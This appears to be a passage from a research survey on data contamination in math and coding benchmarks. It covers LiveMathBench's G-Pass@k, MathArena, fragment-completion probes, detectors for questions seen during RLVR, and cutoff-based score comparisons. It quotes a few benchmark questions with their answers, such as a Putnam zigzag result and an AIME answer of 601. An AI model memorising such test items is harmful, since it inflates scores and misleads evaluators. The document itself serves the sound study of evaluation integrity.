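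One Putnam question concerns "zigzag" sequences, which alternately rise and fall. The task is to find the average length of the longest zigzag that can be picked out of n random numbers without reordering them. The answer is (2n + 2)/3. With three numbers, four of the six possible orders are zigzags of length 3, and the other two only rise or only fall, so their longest zigzag has length 2. The average is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2)/6 = 8/3, which matches the formula. Because many answers are expressions like this one, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is used to check whether a response matches the stored answer.

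The same question was on the Putnam exam in December 2023, a year before the edition appeared, so a model with a training cutoff in mid-2024 could have seen it along with published solutions. LiveMathBench dates its editions but not the individual questions, so testers can't choose a time window as they can with LiveCodeBench. Another concern is that the mock exam questions probably resemble older ones closely, because they are meant to prepare students for a familiar kind of exam.

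The project's page, OpenCompass' *GPassK* (2024), announced a second edition, v202505, in June 2025. It has 100 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A copy of the page from April 2026 listed no newer edition, and neither did Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, in June 2026, so the benchmark appears to have had only two. People must request access to download the questions, which keeps the dataset away from web crawlers, but the contests it draws on are public.

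LiveMathBench, which uses Chinese and American exam questions, can be confused with LiveAoPSBench, an unrelated benchmark from *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025). LiveAoPSBench has 5,328 questions from 2024, and its leaderboard's web address contains the name "livemathbench".

### Measuring consistency with G-Pass@k

Liu and colleagues introduced LiveMathBench together with G-Pass@k, their measure of consistency. It gives the chance that at least a share τ (tau) of k attempts is right. If a model has made n attempts at a question and c were correct, this chance is

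G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) × C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k)

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. Each term is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain exactly j correct ones.

Suppose a model gets six of eight attempts right, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the attempts:

- 15 sets contain four correct attempts.
- 40 sets contain three correct attempts and one wrong one.
- 15 sets contain two of each.

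Every set has at least one correct attempt, so pass@4 is 100%. The chance that at least three of the four are right is 55/70, or 79%, and the chance that all four are right is 15/70, or 21%. The model's simple accuracy is 75%.

Liu and colleagues also combine the stricter thresholds into one number:

mG-Pass@k = (2/k) × Σ G-Pass@k(i/k)

where i runs over the whole numbers above k/2, up to k. When k is even, as in all their tests, this is the average over every requirement stricter than half right. In the example, the requirements are three of four and four of four, so mG-Pass@4 is the average of 79% and 21%, which is 50%.

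They recommend making at least three times as many attempts as k, because the results fluctuate with fewer. For their main results they used k = 16 and 48 attempts per question. They also report "greedy" accuracy, from a single answer in which the model always picks the most likely next word. The table gives results for the December 2024 edition, in percent. These models are now old, but the figures show how much a model's score depends on the measure used.

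| Model | Greedy | At least 8 of 16 right | At least 12 of 16 right | All 16 right | mG-Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B | 67.7 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 54.5 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 40.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |

DeepSeek R1 scores about 12 points lower when all 16 attempts must be right than it does on greedy accuracy, and QwQ-32B-Preview scores almost 33 points lower. The stricter measure can also reverse a ranking. QwQ is five points ahead of DeepSeek's distilled model (a smaller model trained on R1's output) on greedy accuracy, but 14 points behind when all 16 attempts must be right.

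The losses are largest on hard questions. On the mock entrance exams, QwQ had a pass@16 of 92.3% and a greedy score of 86.4%. On the Putnam questions, its pass@16 was nearly as high, at 88.4%, but its greedy score was 27.3%, or three questions out of 11. Liu and colleagues conjecture that models learn superficial patterns, which help them find an answer occasionally but not reliably. A simpler explanation is that a hard problem needs an idea that the model only sometimes finds, which could happen without memorization.

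They also made a "hard" version of the benchmark from 45 items, 21 in English and 24 in Chinese, on which QwQ and OpenAI's o1-mini had done poorly. OpenCompass lists greedy-decoding scores of 15.6% for QwQ and 42.2% for R1 on this version. The comparison is unfair to QwQ because its failures helped determine which questions to include.

Two models with 50% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency if one always solves the same half of the questions and the other has a 50% chance on every question. When all 16 attempts must be right, the first still scores 50%, while the second is expected to get credit for about one question in 65,000. Neither score shows whether the questions were in the training data, since a model could be consistent because it has memorized the answers or because it has mastered the method.

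Liu and colleagues tested whether contamination widens the gap between a model's greedy score and its score for getting all 16 attempts right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200,000 items from NuminaMath and added 0, 6, 8, 10 or 16 rounds of test data. Without the test data, the greedy score was 5 points higher than the other score. With it, the gap was between 18 and 26 points, so the leaked questions raised the greedy score more than they improved consistency. A wide gap is not a reliable sign of contamination, though. Hard questions can also produce one, and the gap may grow simply because the greedy score rises, since a model with a low greedy score can't have a wide gap.

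### MathArena

LiveCodeBench stores dated problems and lets testers choose a date range later. MathArena instead tests the models available when a contest takes place, usually within hours or a few days of the contest. For 2025, Balunovic and colleagues report on 162 problems. Of these, 130 come from four contests with final answers: AIME, HMMT (run by students at Harvard and MIT), BRUMO (Brown University) and CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon). Two olympiads that require proofs, the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad, supply six problems each. The remaining 20 are recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that usually require a computer program, and models may run code to solve them.

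Balunovic and colleagues choose respected contests that are still difficult for models. They tried the Kangaroo contest but left it out because models already solved almost all of its problems. Contest organizers try to avoid reusing old problems, which gives the benchmark some further protection against contamination. Even so, eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem closely resembled problems online.

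After a contest, MathArena copies the problems and checks the text by hand for mistakes. Each model attempts every question four times, and its score is the average. MathArena uses the developer's recommended settings without tuning them. It includes a reasoning model if the model competes for the top score, is among the best open models or gives good results for its cost.

MathArena checks final answers with its symbolic parser and a language-model judge. The software also flags very short responses, which the company running the model may have cut off, and responses where the right answer appears in the working but the parser failed to extract it. A person reviews the flagged responses and may rerun a model through another company if its responses are often cut short. For proofs, two people independently grade each anonymized solution.

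In principle, a developer could train a closed model on the new problems in the few days before the test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because training normally takes longer. A larger risk comes from models released after the contest, which MathArena adds to the same leaderboard with a warning mark. Some marked models may not have seen the problems, since a model can come out months after its training cutoff, but the mark covers many of the best scores. GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 had the highest averages on the four final-answer contests, and all three came out after those contests. Their scores are still useful, but the timing no longer guarantees that the problems were new to them.

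The published margins of error can also be too small. GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, with a margin of 2.4 points. The standard formula gives that margin for 520 independent answers, but these answers came from four attempts at each of 130 questions. A model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again, so the attempts aren't independent. Counting each question once would give a margin of 4.9 points, and the right margin for how GPT-5 would do on other contests of this kind lies between the two.

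MathArena has since grown beyond contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as a platform for evaluating research mathematics, with several benchmarks and regular tests of new models.

None of these designs prevents a model from training on similar older problems. The table compares the other main features of LiveCodeBench, LiveCodeBench Pro, LiveMathBench and the 2025 MathArena contests.

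| | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench Pro | LiveMathBench | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | LeetCode, AtCoder and a little Codeforces | Codeforces, ICPC and the informatics olympiad | AMC, Putnam, Chinese olympiad and mock entrance exams | AIME, university-run contests, proof olympiads and Project Euler |
| Dating | Contest date on every problem | Problem saved during the contest | Date of the edition only | Models tested within hours or days, with a mark on later ones |
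| Size | 1,055 problems in version 6 | 584 problems in June 2025 | 119 questions in two languages, then 100 | 162 problems |
| Renewal | Six releases, none newer than version 6 by July 2026 | Designed for daily updates | Two editions, apparently none since May 2025 | With each new contest |
| Left unprotected | Scores from windows that start before the cutoff, and wrong code that passes weak tests | Models trained after solutions appear | Older questions within an edition | Models released after the contest |

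## Whether models can recite test questions from a fragment

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still look for traces of a test question in the model. The simplest method is to give the model the beginning of the question and see whether it writes the rest. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues used this method to investigate why training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 scores of Alibaba's Qwen models but not those of Meta's Llama.

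Wu and colleagues cut off each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and gave the model the fragment as plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. The model continued the text by picking the most likely next word each time. They measured the completion rate, which is the share of questions for which the model wrote the missing text exactly, and the answer accuracy, which is the share for which the correct final answer appeared somewhere in the continuation.

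The first 40% of a MATH-500 question about 2^24 reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the fragment suggests powers or 2^24, so the model could hardly have guessed this ending. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different, multiple-choice question about divisors and answered 16.

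### Completion rates on old and new tests

The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two models completed exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen with extra training on mathematics. Both models came out in 2024, before AIME 2025 and the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Llama3.1-8B, given 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Llama3.1-8B, given 80% |
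|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Even when given only the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the questions in MATH-500. It completed none of the new questions when given the first 60%, although it should have completed some if it were just unusually good at predicting mathematical text. MinervaMath, a test from 2022, shows that a model doesn't necessarily learn to recite a test just because the test is old and public.

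The answer accuracies are harder to interpret. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4%. But Llama answered only 1.6% correctly when given the complete questions, so its score had little room to fall. Llama's chat version scored 43.6% on complete questions and 15.0% on the fragments, keeping about a third of its score. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept a similar share, falling from 83.6% to 31.8%.

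Two years of the AIME give a cleaner comparison because the model and the type of exam stay the same. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of AIME 2024 from the full text and 14.2% from the first 40% of each question. On AIME 2025, it solved 6.9% from the full text and none from the first 40%. The model therefore kept most of its 2024 score without the last 60% of each question, though each exam has only 30 questions.

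### Endings a model can guess

Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed three, although both models came out before the contest. Many AIME questions express the answer as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and end with "Find m + n." A model trained on older exams can supply those words for a question it has never seen.

A model can guess the rest of some questions, so a completion rate needs a baseline, such as the rate on similar questions that are newer than the model. The 16.7% rate on AIME 2025 suggests that guessing accounts for part of the 56.7% rate on AIME 2024. When given 60% of each question, the model completed none from AIME 2025, so guessing is a poor explanation for the six it completed from AIME 2024.

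Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often the probe gives false alarms by testing seven open models on the 60 questions from AIME 2025 and 2026. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 exam, but the 2026 exam is newer than all seven. No model completed any question exactly when given 40% or 60% of its text. When given 80%, the models completed 8.6% of questions exactly overall and 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone.

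Some researchers also count near matches. They use ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, and flag a question when the score is at least 0.75. With this looser rule, Anand found false alarms even at 60%. The false-alarm rate was 2.1% across all models and 6.7% for the model with the highest rate.

The number of missing words also affects how often models are flagged. MATH-500 questions are often short, and when they are cut at 60%, eight or fewer words are missing from 36% of them. The looser rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 31.5% of all MATH-500 questions but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words missing. Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" explain only about a fifth of the flags across the seven models. More often, the beginning of a question largely determines its ending.

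Anand's clean result for exact completions from the first 60% of a question may not fully apply to MATH-500, because AIME questions are usually longer. Still, five of the seven models exactly completed only 1.2% to 3.0% of MATH-500 questions from that point, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% in the earlier study, so guessing can explain only a small part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6%.

Another possible baseline is how models from other families complete the same question. Anand treated a flag as specific to one model only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families was below 0.5. This criterion reduced the flagged share of MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. However, it also discards real traces of any question that most of the families trained on.

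Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a question, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and preferring exact matches to ROUGE-L scores.

### What a completed question proves

If a model exactly reproduces a question's long, unpredictable ending, it has almost certainly trained on the question or a close copy, but the completion doesn't show which. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the passages.

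Deleting partial matches as well lowered the figure to about 1%, so most of the completions left after exact matches were deleted had come from near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces. A few had come from predictable text such as counting. The difference between an exact copy and a near-copy matters less for a benchmark than it may in a copyright dispute, because training on either one is contamination.

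A model may also have seen a question without knowing its answer. Given 60% of each AIME 2024 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six exactly but produced only four correct answers in total, so it recited at least two questions that it then got wrong. It might have solved other questions without having seen them. The question about 2^24, for example, only requires counting the divisors of 24, which a model that scores 72.2% on MATH-500 could plausibly do.

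Sometimes the output does suggest a memorized answer. One AIME 2024 question asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers a, b and c that satisfy two equations. Given a fragment that stopped before the equations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out both, including one that sets a sum of six products equal to 6,000,000. It then proposed checking every possibility with a Python program and gave the correct answer, 601, as the program's output. But nobody had run the program, and the model can't have checked the more than 45,000 combinations itself, so it most likely recalled the number.

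### Why a failed completion proves little

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues repeat the probe on Qwen3, the next generation of Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 questions that each model completed exactly when given 60% of the text. It covers the base models and the finished models that Alibaba developed from them.

| Size | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.8 | 5.2 |
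| 8 billion parameters | 32.0 | 5.8 |
| 14 billion parameters | 43.6 | 7.4 |

On AIME 2024, the largest base model completed a third of the questions from a fragment, while its chat version completed none. The chat models had the same pretraining, so they had seen whatever the base models had seen. Part of the drop may come from the probe itself, since a chat model may start to answer a fragment instead of continuing it.

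Anand found a similar gap for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. It exactly completed 2.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Later training can make earlier exposure harder to detect, and the model may still benefit from that exposure even when it can no longer recite the text.

This probe may not give a usable result with commercial chat models. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, tested three frontier models by asking them to continue its longer questions from the first 35%. In one version, the models also got the exam's name and year as a hint. They mostly refused or wrote poor continuations. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence of simple memorization, but a refusal isn't evidence for or against it.

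The probe can miss reworded copies too. A model that trained on the paraphrased forum post about number bases could learn the answer, 70, without learning to complete the AIME's version word for word. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. They conclude that outside probes can't show that a closed model is free of contamination.

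The probe is also badly suited to leaks during RLVR, which never trains the model to write the question.

### Detecting questions seen during RLVR

Most older contamination detectors rely on probabilities. When a model trains directly on a text, it learns to give the text's words a higher probability, which lowers a measure called perplexity. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no fixed text to learn, because it trains the model on solutions the model writes itself.

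In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the older detectors still work. They deliberately added half of the AIME 2024 questions and half of the AIME 2025 questions to a set of RLVR training problems, then used it to train a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. They ran similar tests with two kinds of artificial logic puzzle, which can't have leaked during pretraining.

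Tao and colleagues judged each detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen planted question higher than a randomly chosen held-back one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Five older detectors had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59, even though the researchers had adapted them to examine the models' answers instead of the questions.

Their own detector, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of RLVR to narrow a model's reasoning to a few successful paths. It works in three steps:

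1. The model solves the question, always choosing the most likely next word.
2. The model sees its solution and has to produce a different one.
3. A program compares how the model's uncertainty about the next word rises and falls over the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, the detector treats the question as one the model probably trained on.

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on the DeepSeek model. On AIME 2025 alone, the figures were 0.72 and 0.61. These AIME figures are weak evidence on their own because they compare only 15 planted questions with 15 others, which gives a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way.

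Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, look for the same narrowing in a simpler way. Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 solutions to a question. It measures the distance between each pair as the number of edits needed to turn one solution into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It then takes each solution's distance to its closest match and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average means several solutions are nearly the same.

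RLVR also makes solutions to questions outside the training set more uniform. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and counted three-word pieces of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the solutions to a question. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for questions in the training set, and from 840 to 3,476 for questions outside it. The detector therefore has to distinguish the two groups by how uniform their solutions are.

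Min-kNN Distance had an average AUC of 0.70 across eight models. On one model, rewording the training questions lowered its AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, so it can catch paraphrases that the fragment probe would miss. On a model trained on both code and mathematics, its AUC was lower for code (0.69) than for mathematics (0.80), perhaps because there are more ways to write a correct program.

For four of the eight models, the comparison may overstate the detector's accuracy. The seen questions came from the models' RLVR training sets, while the unseen ones came mostly from very hard tests such as BeyondAIME and Omni-MATH. A model may write more varied solutions to a harder question whether or not it has trained on it. The other four models trained on logic puzzles, and their seen and unseen questions were of the same kind. The AUCs on those models ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, which suggests that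 the signal is real but varies a lot.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal activity instead of its output. They blank out key information in a question and measure how far this activity shifts, compared with the shift for similar questions. They also measure how much the activity varies when they reword the blanked question. They tested three models, using 30 training problems for each and the 30 AIME 2026 questions as the unseen set, so differences between the sources could again affect the result.

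The table compares the AUCs from the three studies. The first column of numbers gives the averages for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and the last column gives the range across three models.

| Detector | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gwak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 and 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Min-kNN Distance | Not tested | 0.70 | Not tested |
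| LaRA | Not tested | Not tested | 0.54 to 0.80 |

Self-Critique did well in the study that introduced it but was close to chance on average in the next one. None of these studies independently tests Min-kNN Distance or LaRA. LaRA did worse than both perplexity and Self-Critique on one of the three models it was tested on, and on another its AUC of 0.54 was indistinguishable from chance.

Leaks of old public questions are also harder to detect, because the questions may have leaked during both pretraining and RLVR. The GSM8K test, for example, is widely thought to have leaked into pretraining data. Tao and colleagues added half of its questions to a model's RLVR training, and the Self-Critique detector was much better at identifying the added questions that showed weaker signs of pretraining exposure. Zhang and colleagues found the same for the Min-kNN Distance detector. These detectors are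 therefore least reliable on the well-known questions that developers are most likely to have trained on.

Even the best of these results is too weak to determine whether a model trained on a particular question. On the model where LaRA did best, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen questions identified 46% of the seen ones. If 50 questions in a 500-question test had leaked, a detector with those rates would flag 23 of the leaked questions and about 22 of the clean ones, so nearly half of the flagged questions would be clean.

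## Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff

A model that has trained on old test questions should do worse on questions published after its training cutoff. Live benchmarks date their questions, which makes this easy to check. The check needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial chat models that refuse to complete a fragment of a question. But scores can also fall around a cutoff for reasons unrelated to contamination.

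### The drops in LiveCodeBench

The best-known results are from 2024, when Jain and colleagues plotted monthly scores on LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. The instruction-trained version's scores also dropped sharply after August on writing code, repairing it and predicting its output. The base model had the same drop, so the leaked problems were probably in the pretraining data. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

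The benchmark had only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about 23 points. Even so, chance can't explain a fall from 60% to almost nothing. The evidence for Codestral, Mistral's coding model, is weaker. It solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of those released later. Judging by how the benchmark grew, the first period has around 330 problems and the second around 180, so the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, roughly the size of the drop. Jain and colleagues give November 2023 as GPT-4o's training cutoff, and its scores also fell on LeetCode problems released from then on.

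The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly smooth for all models, except perhaps in May and June 2023. GPT-4-Turbo showed no sharp drop on either site. Its April 2023 cutoff is earlier than every problem in the benchmark, so it had no leaked problems to benefit from. If DeepSeek's scores had fallen because LeetCode became much harder in September 2023, GPT-4-Turbo's score should have fallen too. Claude 3 also showed no sharp drop on either site, even though its August 2023 cutoff would have let it train on the first four months of problems.

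### Other explanations for a drop

A model can score lower on problems from after its training cutoff without any leakage if those problems are harder. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the later contests in LiveCodeBench as harder. Difficulty also complicates date comparisons in mathematics. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models' scores on olympiad problems from before and after their cutoffs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older ones. All three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results were mixed or reversed for the European Girls' and Asian Pacific olympiads. Leakage alone is unlikely to produce a reversal, so differences in difficulty probably contribute to these results.

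The mix of sites can also change. Suppose a model always solves 50% of LeetCode problems and 20% of AtCoder problems. If LeetCode's share of the benchmark falls from 60% to 40%, the model's overall score falls from 38% to 32%, although it does no worse on either site. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the LeetCode results separately.

Cutoff dates are also less exact than the comparison requires. Developers usually give only a month, and researchers don't always use the same one. Jain and colleagues put GPT-4o's cutoff in November 2023, while Zhang and Stadie put it in October. Other disagreements are much larger:

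- For DeepSeek-R1, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, give a cutoff of October 2023, and July 2024 for an updated version. Zhang and Stadie count R1 among the models with a cutoff after April 2025.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* gives January 1, 2025. Zhang and Stadie again assume a date after April 2025.

Assuming the wrong cutoff, whether too early or too late, tends to hide contamination by shrinking the drop in score from old questions to new ones. If the assumed cutoff is too early, the training data included some of the supposedly new questions, which raises the score on the "new" group. If it is too late, some of the supposedly old questions were new to the model, which lowers the score on the "old" group. Jain and colleagues risk the second error by using a model's release date when its cutoff is unpublished.

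A published cutoff date may be correct but refer only to pretraining. The developer may later train the model on newer contest problems, during instruction training or RLVR, in which case the model has seen problems from both before and after the cutoff. Problems from the last weeks before the cutoff may also barely appear in the training data, because solutions and discussions accumulate on the web after a contest. The score may therefore decline gradually instead of dropping at the cutoff.

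### Subtracting the drop of a control model

Comparing the model with a second one, as with DeepSeek and GPT-4-Turbo, can show how much of a drop comes from the questions. Suppose the model under study, called the target, scores 60% on problems from before its cutoff and 40% on problems from after it. A control model that has trained on neither group scores 52% and 44% on the same problems. The control lost 8 points, presumably because the newer problems are harder. If the target would also have lost 8 points without any leakage, the calculation is

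(60 − 40) − (52 − 44) = 12

and 12 of the target's 20 points remain unexplained.

Either leakage or chance could account for those 12 points. With 200 problems in each group, the margin of error would be about 14 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The actual margin would be smaller because both models answer the same problems. The result also assumes that harder problems account for 8 points of the target's loss. If they affect the target more than the control and account for 15 points, only 5 remain for leakage to explain.

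### Why the scores alone cannot measure leakage

In August 2026, Zhang and Stadie proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. However many questions a model answers, its scores before and after the cutoff can't show how much leakage has raised them. They split the model's error rate into two parts:

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here x is a question's difficulty, and g is its date minus the cutoff date, so g is negative for questions from before the cutoff. The variable m is the observed error rate. The error rate the model would have without leaked information is m₀, and L is how much leakage lowers it. Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is never negative and is zero for questions from after the cutoff.

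For new questions, the observed error rate is therefore the honest one. For old questions, researchers observe only the difference between m₀ and L. A low error rate on old questions could mean that they were easy for the model, or that they were hard and the model had seen the answers. The average inflation of the old score, B, can lie anywhere in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average observed error on old questions)

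The upper limit on inflation is the model's score on the old questions. For the model that scored 60% on the old questions and 40% on the new ones, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points. It would be 0 if the model recalled none of the solutions and the new questions are harder. It would be 60 if the model recalled the solution to every old question it got right and would have solved none of them otherwise. Adding more questions would measure both scores more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range.

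Differences in difficulty can similarly hide leakage when there is no drop. A model that scores 50% on both groups may have no leakage, or leakage may have raised its score on the old problems from 40% to 50% while the new problems happen to be easier.

Zhang and Stadie also show that scores can drop even when leakage is impossible. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about real events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model's knowledge of the world going out of date, which gives it a legitimate advantage on events closer to its cutoff. When they gave all five models questions from the same short period, none of the gaps was significant. This effect is probably weaker in programming contests, because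 knowledge of algorithms goes out of date much more slowly than knowledge of politics. A gradual rise in difficulty would produce the same pattern, though.

The theorem allows the error rate without contamination to change over time in any way, though most researchers would allow less variation. It is hard to believe that DeepSeek's base model could, without contamination, solve 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from four months later, while GPT-4-Turbo's scores stayed steady. But this argument uses information beyond the model's own scores, namely GPT-4-Turbo's scores and DeepSeek's release date.

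### A jump at the cutoff or a matched control

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to supply the missing information. One is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, a method that economists call regression discontinuity. Problems from the week before and the week after should be about equally hard, but the model can have trained only on the earlier ones. The jump is

J = (error rate just after the cutoff) − (error rate just before it)

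and it equals the leakage just before the cutoff if the honest error rate changes smoothly there. A contest site that changes its format in the same month would violate this assumption.

The jump also does not measure leakage on much older problems, which could be greater because their solutions have had more time to spread online. To estimate that leakage, researchers would have to use the model's scores on new problems to project how it would have scored on the old ones without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o, the estimated inflation ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used, so they report only the jump.

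Their other method, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts a control model's drop in score from the target's, as in the example above. It can measure the average leakage over all the old questions if the control has seen none of them and if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount over time. The models don't have to be equally good, since a constant difference between them cancels out.

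The ideal control would be the same model trained without the leaked questions. Hubble, a set of models for studying memorization, includes pairs in which only one model had test questions added to its training data. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis of the 8-billion-parameter pair, a single copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point and 16 copies raised it by 21. Outsiders can't train a matching copy of a commercial model, so they must choose a control from existing models.

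A poorly chosen control model can create the appearance of leakage. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a training cutoff earlier than every LiveCodeBench problem, which makes it an uncontaminated control for GPT-4o. With this control, GPT-4o's estimated score inflation is 14.5 to 16.8 points. Zhang and Stadie reject this estimate because the correlation between the two models' quarterly scores was below 0.4. A weaker control may fail so many problems in every period that its score barely reflects changes in difficulty, so the comparison subtracts too little of the target model's drop. However, leakage in GPT-4o's scores would also lower the correlation, so this check can't fully distinguish a bad control from a contaminated target.

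To test the methods on models where they knew whether outcomes had leaked, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style articles about forecasting questions. The articles included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The jump at an artificial cutoff was 0.052 on their scoring scale for the copy with the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, so the method detected the leak. But the leaked outcomes had raised the score on old questions by only 0.024 on average. Most of those outcomes were "no", which biased the copy trained on them toward answering "no". This bias lowered its score on the new questions and made the jump larger, so the size of a jump can be a poor measure of how much leakage there was.

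Leakage also affects some problems much more than others. For programming, Zhang and Stadie suppose that a model reproduces a memorized solution with probability w and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability p₀. Leakage then raises its chance of success by

w(1 − p₀)

If w is 20%, a problem that the model would solve 90% of the time without leakage gains only 2 percentage points, while one it would solve 10% of the time gains 18. A comparison based on easy problems can therefore miss leakage that substantially raises scores on hard ones.

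### Estimates for six LiveCodeBench models

Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods on LiveCodeBench. For each model, they took the problems from the 160 days on either side of its cutoff, calculated how much its score dropped after the cutoff, and subtracted the average drop of two control models. For GPT-4o, the window contained about 207 problems from before the cutoff and 194 from after it.

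Zhang and Stadie date the controls' training cutoffs later than every problem, so these models may have trained on all the problems, but they can still serve as controls. If a control had an equal chance to see the problems on both sides of October 2023, any change in its score at that date should come from the problems themselves rather than leakage.

The table gives each model's extra drop at its own cutoff, in percentage points. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are adjusted for difficulty by comparing similarly difficult problems. Without that adjustment, the estimates are 9.0 and 9.5 points.

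| Model | Assumed cutoff | Extra drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | 8.9 | 1.5 to 16.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 7.9 | −0.2 to 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |

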